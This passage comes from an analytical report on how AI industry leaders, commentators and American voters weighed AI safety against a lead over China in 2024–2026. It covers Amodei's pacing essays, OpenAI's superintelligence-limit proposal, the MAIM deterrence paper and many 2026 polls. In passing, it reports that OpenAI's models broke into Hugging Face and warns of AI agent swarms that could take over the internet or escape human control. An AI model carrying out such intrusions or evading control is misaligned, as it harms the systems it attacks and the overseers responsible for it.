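Amodei's next long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", appeared in January 2026. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his description of China as "currently autocratic" and running "a high-tech surveillance state". He thought stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He was also sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except perhaps on preventing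 biological attacks, which dictators fear too. But he thought a slight slowdown was possible if chip controls held China back by a few years, because democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

### The pacing essays

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the whole industry to slow down how quickly it makes models more capable. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

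He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so they could verify its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". According to Radio France Internationale, he compared the talks he wanted with China to the Cold War negotiations on limiting strategic weapons.

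In passages of the essay quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argued that Chinese developers would run the risks of losing control that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

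He therefore wanted to widen the lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to stop both smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He thought these measures could widen the lead significantly over three to five years.

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30 and is mostly about American law, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He praised the White House for agreeing to an incident channel with China, but still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

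Within a week Amodei had qualified this, writing on X on December 6 that the United States should not pause unless China did too. He added that the chance of China joining a global pause was "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would have to be verifiable. Amodei also doubted that such a pause would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation among the measures he preferred.

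| Date | Slowing American AI | Advanced chips for China | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | No, build quickly | Withhold | Once democracies are clearly ahead |
| January 2025 | No, extend the lead | Withhold | None proposed |
| January 2026 | Slightly, using time gained by chip controls | Withhold | Unlikely, except perhaps on biological weapons |
| September 2026 | Yes, by no more than the US lead | Withhold | Attempt it, with verification |
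| November 30, 2026 | Yes, but no pause | Withhold | Coordinate on safety |
| December 6, 2026 | Pause only if China does | Withhold | Try for a pause, with little hope |

### What changed for Amodei

Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed and whether an agreement is worth attempting, for reasons that have more to do with AI than with China. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that taking extra time to study current models is worthwhile.

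His most striking change concerns AI that improves AI. In January 2025 he thought it could make a short lead permanent, and in September 2026 it was his first reason for slowing down. These views are compatible, since a process that could give one country lasting dominance could also advance too fast for its engineers to keep up, but he had come to give the second danger much more weight.

Amodei's position on China changed little. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Between his January and September essays, he and Anthropic both restated the older view. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI and mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for democracies to share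 supply chains while denying them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

In his September 2026 plan, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers "an extra year or two". That spring he had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind, so by his own figures an American slowdown that kept the lead could provide a year at most. Chip controls might add more time, but he expected them to take three to five years to have their full effect, and he feared dangerous swarms within one year. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China, which he considered the hardest step.

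Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a similar objection for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. They want the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei and Lifland agree that China must not win, but disagree about whether an American pause should come before or after a Chinese promise. Pausing first would use up some of the lead, but it would also show how Beijing responds when the American government has actually stopped, which nobody knows yet.

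Other critics thought Amodei's language would defeat his purpose. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a grave danger. The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, but conceded that the study did not cover political leaders. China's reaction gives the objection some support, since its commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". But Chinese officials had been complaining about chip controls for years, and gentler wording would have left the controls in place.

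Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop alone but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. A country with the better model can still have worse drone factories. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then imagining it obeying the Chinese government. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei fears that Chinese developers will either lose control of their systems or keep control and use them as weapons. But he doesn't explain why a large American lead would be safe. Bauschard cites a report's warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or sabotage American AI, if it thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead.

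Hawks attacked Amodei from the other side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that winning was what mattered. The economics writer Noah Smith took the danger seriously but argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that the plan was incomplete, because somebody had to make China "properly scared" of AI as well. If he is right, a slowdown may depend on the scientific exchanges that some of its supporters find too slow.

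### OpenAI returns to an old proposal

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay soon after it appeared, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also endorsed it. On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal.

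OpenAI wanted the leading laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each level. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning that even if an AI shares human values, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

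This looks like a reversal of what OpenAI was telling Washington in 2025. In its March advice to the White House on the coming action plan, the company described DeepSeek as state-controlled and argued that the AI race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not use copyrighted works. Two months later Altman testified at a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" and opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models.

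It looks more like a return to what Altman said in 2023. In May 2023, days after he told senators that rules might help China, he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a short plan for governing superintelligence. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI improved each year, and that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might eventually inspect them. In June Altman told a conference in Beijing by video that the world needed Chinese researchers' help to make AI safe. In July 2024 he wrote in The Washington Post that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one, but he still wanted a continuing dialogue with China.

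OpenAI's leaders expressed both ideas from the beginning and emphasised one or the other depending on the audience and the year. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's own models carried out, is a plausible cause of the latest change in emphasis, but the proposal is weaker evidence of a new belief than Amodei's essays are. The 2023 plan limited the speed of progress, and the new proposal adds a limit on how capable AI may become.

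A fixed ceiling on AI ability would erase the American lead if every laboratory in the world accepted it, and could let China pass the United States if only American laboratories did. A company can promise to restrain itself, but only governments can decide whether the ceiling applies worldwide or only to American laboratories.

### Eric Schmidt and deterrence by sabotage

In 2017, and again as chairman of the national security commission, Eric Schmidt advised America to move faster. In 2023 he opposed a pause because it would help China. By 2025 he also opposed an all-out race.

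In March 2025 Eric Schmidt published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Four months earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project" to reach AGI first. "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that China would try to stop such a project, because a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other, and if that country lost control of it, everybody might die.

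They called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country watches the other's largest AI projects. If it sees a bid for dominance, it can start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since each side knows this, neither tries to dominate. All three thought this stand-off already existed in rough form. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to tell each other which actions would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that show whether a project keeps within agreed limits without exposing its secrets.

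The proposal requires only that China expect a sprint to fail, so the United States doesn't have to trust it to keep a promise. Nor is the proposal a plan for racing, since the United States would accept the same threat against its own projects. Of the four outcomes described at the start, deterrence is supposed to remove the tempting one, in which a country races while its rival stands still.

Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on how likely sabotage is. Suppose a country gains *V* if its bid succeeds and loses *C* if its rival sabotages it. The bid is a losing gamble only if the chance of sabotage is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). If lasting dominance is worth nine times as much as the destroyed data centres, that chance has to exceed 90 percent. Nuclear deterrence can work with a much lower chance of retaliation, because a country that expects to lose its cities may put that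 loss at nine times any possible gain. The chance then has to exceed only 10 percent.

Sabotage would therefore have to work very reliably, and it might not. A country could spread its training over many sites or bury them. An improvement in algorithms might make a small project dangerous, and foreign spies might notice too late. The two governments might also disagree about where ordinary progress ends and a bid for dominance begins, and one might start a war over a commercial product. The paper proposes to address most of these problems with better information, through spying or inspection, which brings its plan closer to the verified agreements that other people want.

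The paper shows that Schmidt had changed his mind about what competition could achieve, though he still favored competing. Besides deterrence, he and his co-authors wanted the United States to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, make more chips at home and buy more drones. In July 2025 Schmidt told an AI conference in Shanghai that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The following month he and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI while China was putting existing AI to use throughout its economy, and that the United States should compete there too.

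On January 21, 2025, six weeks before the paper he co-wrote appeared, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan, according to Transformer. A reader who saw only the advertisement or only the paper could have misjudged his position. He probably didn't reverse his views in six weeks, and more likely believed that the United States should be ahead in AI generally but should not try to seize superintelligence alone.

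### Friedman and Bannon

Two commentators are often cited as signs of a shift, though neither changed position much. Thomas Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times, argued in September 2025 that AI was the one danger that should unite the United States and China. He had developed the argument with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. They wanted both countries to require AI systems to include a common mechanism that would check each action beforehand against the law and basic moral rules. Friedman feared that otherwise each country would come to distrust every product from the other that contained AI, as Americans already distrusted TikTok.

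Friedman's proposal would be hard to carry out. Engineers would have to build a check that a clever AI system could not evade, and the American and Chinese governments, which disagree about what the law should forbid, would have to cooperate. The proposal is only modest evidence of changing opinion, because Friedman has favoured engagement with China for decades and was extending that view to AI.

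Steve Bannon has been hostile to the Chinese government for almost as long. In 2019 he helped revive a Cold War pressure group, the Committee on the Present Danger, with China as its target. He gave no sign of having softened when he signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. He also distrusts the American companies that are building it, so his signature is not evidence that he wants an agreement with Beijing.

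### Two who held firm

Marc Andreessen, whose firm is among the largest investors in American technology start-ups, made the case for racing China in a June 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. He called Chinese global domination through AI the technology's greatest risk, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling people and wants to spread that system abroad. He proposed putting AI to use throughout American life as fast as possible, and borrowed Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." In January 2025 he called DeepSeek's new model "AI's Sputnik moment". That summer his firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political organisation that campaigns against strict AI rules.

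David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had a different reason, which more directly addressed the fear of superintelligence. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer" predictions had wrongly assumed one company's AI would start to improve itself and leave every rival behind. Instead, he argued, the best models were at about the same level, and several companies were competing to sell them. If no system is about to pull far ahead, a slowdown gives China time and adds little safety. In October he accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulations that suited it.

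Sacks had good evidence in 2025, but in 2026 Amodei, Altman and others began to report that AI was speeding up its own development. Those reports do not by themselves refute his argument, since several companies can accelerate together and stay level, but they do weaken his assurance that progress would remain gradual. The statements by Sacks and Andreessen described here all predate the breaches of July 2026. They are evidence that DeepSeek's rise did not change either man's views, but they do not show how either responded to the later alarms.

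According to Parekh, Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed an AI slowdown in September 2026, two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Huang had also spent a year trying to sell better chips to China, so an opponent of a slowdown can be friendlier to Chinese customers than a supporter of one.

### What the companies stood to gain

Nearly all these people profit from the policies they recommend. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first pacing essay, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf was willing to believe that Amodei was sincere, but objected to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should develop AI.

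Chinese critics concentrated on the chip controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that restrictions on Chinese companies protected Anthropic's business, which faced growing competition from cheap Chinese models that anyone could download. Fudan University analysts had already found that Amodei's June proposals overlapped with Anthropic's commercial interests. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly complained that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his own company.

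These interests explain the position Amodei kept better than the one he changed. Keeping chips away from Chinese rivals would have benefited Anthropic in both 2024 and 2026, and he argued for it throughout. Anthropic also had the same interest in moving fast in both years, yet he came to argue for slowing down. The share sale is a newer motive, but it could be a reason to argue for or against slowing down. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful may impress investors, while a six-week delay in training the next model costs money. Anthropic also did not gain customers by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies.

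OpenAI's proposal raises a similar doubt. A ceiling on AI ability hurts the leading company most, and by September Karpf thought that Anthropic was beating OpenAI. Brockman, who signed the proposal, was also one of the first large donors to Leading the Future. He may see no conflict between supporting national or industry-wide limits and opposing a patchwork of state laws, but a reader has reason not to conclude that OpenAI wants a binding rule until it supports one.

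Huang had the clearest financial interest, since Nvidia sells more chips when companies build AI faster and when it is allowed to sell to China. Schmidt invests in AI and military drones, and Wang's company had contracts with the Pentagon. A race would serve those interests, which makes Schmidt and Wang's joint argument against a race for superintelligence somewhat more believable.

### Surveys and counts

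Individual histories can show that a person moved, but they cannot show how many others did. Surveys of defined groups could do that if they repeated a question about China. Several well-known ones measured something nearby:

- In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, many of them outside the United States. The researchers trusted international and scientific organisations most to develop AI in the public interest, and had little trust in Chinese technology companies or national militaries.
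- Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute asked 119 chief executives in June 2023 about the danger of AI. Forty-two percent thought it could destroy humanity within five to ten years.
- The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, and 56 percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much.

All three asked about trust, danger or domestic rules. An executive who fears that AI could cause human extinction may want a treaty with China or want America to develop advanced AI first, and Amodei has cited this fear as a reason for each at different times.

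Counting words in speeches and articles would cover many more people, but the counts are easy to misread. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's September essay and cited them as evidence that he was exaggerating a Chinese threat. In some of those mentions, he says that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. A count of the word "race" would have the same problem, since people who reject the idea use the word as often as people who accept it. A useful count would have to record what each speaker wanted the two countries to do.

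## 2026: what voters choose between AI safety and a lead over China

Pollsters asked Americans about AI more than a dozen times in 2026. In April, most voters preferred strict AI rules even if China took the lead. In June, fewer than half of adults thought it very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In September, the public was split over a slowdown that might let other countries get ahead. These results are compatible because each pollster asked people to weigh something different.

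Several of the most useful polls came before the September warnings. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) summarises an April survey of registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) followed around the start of June. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the questions and results of a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which had surveyed voters for TIME in 2024. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey from late June, and *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) analyses a July survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

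Other pollsters surveyed Americans in September, while company leaders were calling for slower AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describe a Politico poll. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of likely voters, and CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) two days later. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled adults from September 24 to 28. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported its findings in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30.

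The table shortens the questions. Its wording is based on the questionnaires for the Reagan Institute, Pew, the AI Policy Institute and *Trump and AI*, and on published descriptions for the others, so a word such as "acceptable" in those may be a journalist's.

| Question type | Date and sponsor | Sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of leading | June 22–28, Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults | Importance of the US being the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
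| Importance of leading | September 24–28, AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 adults | Importance of several government aims, each rated separately | Extremely or very important: human control of AI about 80%, competing with China slightly under half |
| Concern about China | May 26–June 3, Ronald Reagan Institute | Half of 1,254 adults | Concern about China developing more advanced AI than the US | 75% concerned, 24% not |
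| Trade-off, lead at risk | April 3–7, Change Research, reported by Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Trade-off, lead at risk | September, Politico, reported by Goddard | Over 2,000 adults | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk from AI | Split |
| Trade-off, safety or speed | June 10–11, AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Review advanced models for serious risks, or avoid new requirements and help US companies develop AI quickly | 69% review, 19% speed |
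| Trade-off, safety or speed | September 15–16, *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters | Prioritise safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Trade-off, safety or speed | Released September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Pace | September 24–28, AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
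| Pace | Released September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | What US companies should do, with four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Pace | Released September 18, CBS News | Americans | Slow AI development or stop it | Slow it, but do not stop it |
| Pace | September, Politico, reported by Landymore | Over 2,000 adults | AI is now advanced enough to pause development | 48% agree |
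| Ban | June 10–11, AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Ban | June 10–11, AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban, or required safety and security measures | 21% ban, 66% required measures |
| Risks and benefits | July 10–21, Chicago Council, reported by El Baz and Bach | Americans | Whether AI's benefits are worth its social and political risks | 39% not worth it, 21% worth it, 40% do not know enough |
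| International standards | June 10–11, AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI | 55% support, 26% oppose |

### How much Americans want to lead

In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent of adults called American leadership in AI extremely important, 21 percent very important, 34 percent somewhat important, 13 percent not too important and 9 percent not at all important. It is therefore accurate to report either that 43 percent consider leadership at least very important or that 77 percent consider it at least somewhat important.

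In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's 77 percent is a closer match for that figure than its 43 percent. Using the 43 percent would make it look as if the desire to lead had collapsed.

In another survey from the spring of 2025, 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37 percent rated it at ten. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* calls this "a resounding yes", but a six is a mild yes, about as strong as Pew's "somewhat important".

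AP-NORC asked people to rate several aims on one scale, so their order is more informative than any single rating. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting workers. About half said so about technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar order from a March poll. A coalition of artists and other creative workers who want limits on AI sponsored that poll, so AP-NORC's result is the better evidence. Neither result shows which aims people would give up for others.

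Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Age groups differed more, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. A larger share of people under 30, 36 percent, thought leadership unimportant.

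Young people's preference for Democrats cannot explain the age gap. If only party mattered, even in an age group made up entirely of Democrats, 34 percent would consider leadership very important, and the share among under-30s is well below that. Men were more likely than women to hold this view (50 percent to 36), and people with a bachelor's degree were more likely to hold it than people without one (50 percent to 39).

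Most estimates put the United States some months ahead of China in frontier models, but only 12 percent of Pew Research Center's respondents thought their country was ahead. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 percent against 30), and women were more likely than men (41 against 31). Democrats and women also attached less importance to leading, so believing that the country is behind evidently does not by itself make people want to catch up.

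The belief that China is already ahead also complicates any question about giving up the American lead. Some people who hold it may feel they have nothing to lose by accepting strict rules, while others may think the country can't risk them. Pollsters would need to ask in the same survey who is ahead to see how this belief affects the answers.

### Strict rules and a slowdown

Change Research came closest to asking voters to choose between AI safety and a lead over China. Swartz reports that a majority chose stricter regulation even when told it could give China the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than Democrats. Swartz's summary gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow or large.

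The voters who chose safety probably still cared about competition with China. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, most registered voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both the lead and domestic protections, but that most choose safety when they can have only one.

Opinion was more divided in Politico's September poll. According to Goddard, 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore says this group saw at least a "moderate" chance, and includes the 17 percent of the public who were almost certain that AI could do it. But respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the danger. If about half said it was not, at least 13 percent of the public (63 + 50 − 100) thought AI might destroy humanity but would not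 risk falling behind to prevent it.

This position can be coherent. Someone may expect China to build the dangerous system anyway. An American slowdown would then give up the lead without removing the threat.

The two pollsters asked about different policies. Strict rules could mean testing a model or reporting accidents, and a voter can hope that American companies will do both and keep their lead. A slowdown deliberately gives up speed, which makes losing the lead more likely. Change Research also named China as the rival, while Politico's question, at least in Goddard's account, was about falling behind in general.

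Quinnipiac's results from the same month suggest that the split in Politico's poll came more from the risk of falling behind than from a general dislike of slower AI development. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 77 percent chose stopping or slowing down. The question, as the university describes it, did not mention a rival. Politico's respondents were much more divided when slowing down might mean falling behind. The comparison is limited because the two polls used different questions and samples.

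Events between April and September may also have widened the disagreement. Around the time of Politico's poll, Bessent ruled out a pause and Trump called the danger of AI a hoax. Republicans without a firm opinion in April now had a cue from their party's leader. Goddard quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters were especially keen to maintain a lead.

However, Landymore reports that 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, so most did not think the danger was a hoax. Among Kamala Harris voters, the figure was 70 percent. Forty-four percent of Trump voters and 58 percent of Harris voters agreed with pausing development. The gap between the two groups was 10 points on the danger and 14 on the pause, and that 4-point difference could be due to chance.

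The AI Policy Institute's poll also found people who want both safety and an advantage. Respondents preferred safety reviews to helping companies develop AI quickly, by 69 to 19 percent. When the same respondents were asked about their goals, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers freedom to innovate. At least 40 percent must have chosen both safety reviews and strategic advantage. Sixty-four percent also supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, with 16 percent opposed.

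These voters may think that keeping an advantage depends more on guarding technology than on letting companies hurry. This is close to the position of Dario Amodei and of the senators who wanted both tighter chip controls and safety talks. But the institute's question made the choice easy, because the safety option mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks but not the possibility that reviews might cause America to lose its lead.

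Voters favor safety by an even wider margin when the question doesn't mention foreign competition. In *Trump and AI*, 76 percent of likely voters, including 73 percent of Republicans, chose safety over innovation, while 12 percent chose innovation. In May, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77 percent of registered voters in a Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Neither poll shows how many of these voters would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for safety or regulation.

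### Slowing, pausing and banning

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents about a ban on building any system more powerful than existing ones until research proved that such systems would be safe. Sixty-three percent preferred the ban to having no regulation of AI developers. When the same respondents were asked to choose between the ban and requiring safety and security measures for advanced models, only 21 percent chose the ban.

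That explains the September polls. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 percent of respondents wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose the option to slow down. CBS News similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. In Politico's poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was advanced enough to pause, but many of them might have chosen a slowdown if the question had offered one. Citing the 63 percent as support for a ban, or the 48 percent as support for a pause, would count many people who prefer a milder policy.

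Most Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's poll, 64 percent said it was developing "too fast", and in Quinnipiac's, 77 percent wanted companies to stop or slow down. Neither organisation campaigns on AI. Quinnipiac's figure may be higher partly because it asked what companies should do and gave a safety reason for stopping, while AP-NORC asked only how people saw the speed.

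Voters agree more readily with statements that don't require them to give anything up. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which asked for this kind of agreement, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* compares eight questions about federal oversight from the same poll and reports support of between 59 and 78 percent. These results suggest that most voters favor oversight across the wordings tested, though the level of support depends on the wording.

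Fear of AI is a poor measure of support for an agreement with China, because the kind of danger people have in mind also affects what they might want from China. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said AI agents acting on their own. People who fear a runaway system may see China as another potential victim, while those who fear human misuse may think the Chinese government is likely to misuse AI, and prefer export controls to cooperation.

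### The missing question about an agreement

None of these polls included a question about whether the United States and China should both slow AI development under an agreement, with or without inspectors. The trade-off questions present losing the lead as a result of American caution, so they are closer to measuring support for a unilateral slowdown than for a joint one.

The nearest substitute is the AI Policy Institute's question about working with other countries on shared safety standards, which it compared to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Fifty-five percent of likely voters supported the idea, 26 percent opposed it and 19 percent were not sure. Democrats supported it by 55 to 28 percent, independents by 60 to 16 and Republicans by 49 to 33. Each group had fewer than 400 people, so the six-point difference in support between Democrats and Republicans may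 be due to chance.

But the question implied that China would not take part. Respondents read an argument for shared standards based on "coordinating with allies", and an argument against them that "adversaries like China" would continue "without restrictions". Some supporters may therefore have wanted an alliance against China, and some opponents might have supported the same standards if China had accepted them too. The 55 percent is evidence that most voters do not object to international AI standards on principle, even after reading that they could let foreign governments influence American companies.

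*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyzes a 2025 RAND survey that asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. The second kind of partnership can be entirely American, so the result does not show majority support for international control.

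Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each attitude changed the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above", holding other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent but had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance that people attached to monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent.

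Worry about China thus seems to make people more supportive of American control without turning them against international control. But the multinational option did not name any members, so many respondents may have pictured the United States and its allies, as in the AI Policy Institute's question.

The Politico result may still set a rough minimum for support for a mutual slowdown. People who would slow down at the risk of letting China get ahead should, to be consistent, also accept a slowdown that China joins. They wouldn't need to trust China, because if it cheated they would be in a situation they had already accepted. The public was split on the riskier kind of slowdown in September, so by this reasoning a mutual one should have at least as much support.

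Real respondents may not reason this way. Some might dislike giving Beijing any say over American companies, or fear that Chinese inspectors would steal secrets. The word "China" could also put off people who would support the same policy without it. How many other respondents would object depends largely on trust. In the earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, about three quarters doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would respect limits on AI, which suggests that a promise of inspections could change many answers.

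A pollster could test this with a survey experiment that randomly splits respondents into three groups. The first group would say whether the United States should slow AI development while China continues, the second whether both countries should slow down under an agreement, and the third whether both should slow down under an agreement with inspectors in each country's data centres. The difference in support between the first two groups would show how much opposition comes from fear of falling behind, and the difference between the last two would show how much comes from fear that China would cheat.

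The public's view of concessions to China is only slightly clearer. The Ronald Reagan Institute asked about a trade deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on advanced technology "that could have military uses" in return for rare earths and more sales of farm products. Forty-eight percent supported it and 44 percent opposed it, although the mention of military uses probably reduced support. The same respondents had answered the question about Chinese AI, so at least 23 percent of them were both concerned about China overtaking America in AI and willing to sell it more advanced technology. The 64 percent support for export controls in the AI Policy Institute's poll therefore may not mean that voters would refuse to ease them in a deal. The institutes did not ask whether voters would trade chips for Chinese safety commitments, an exchange that most Washington supporters of talks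 with China oppose.

### Questions asked in more than one year

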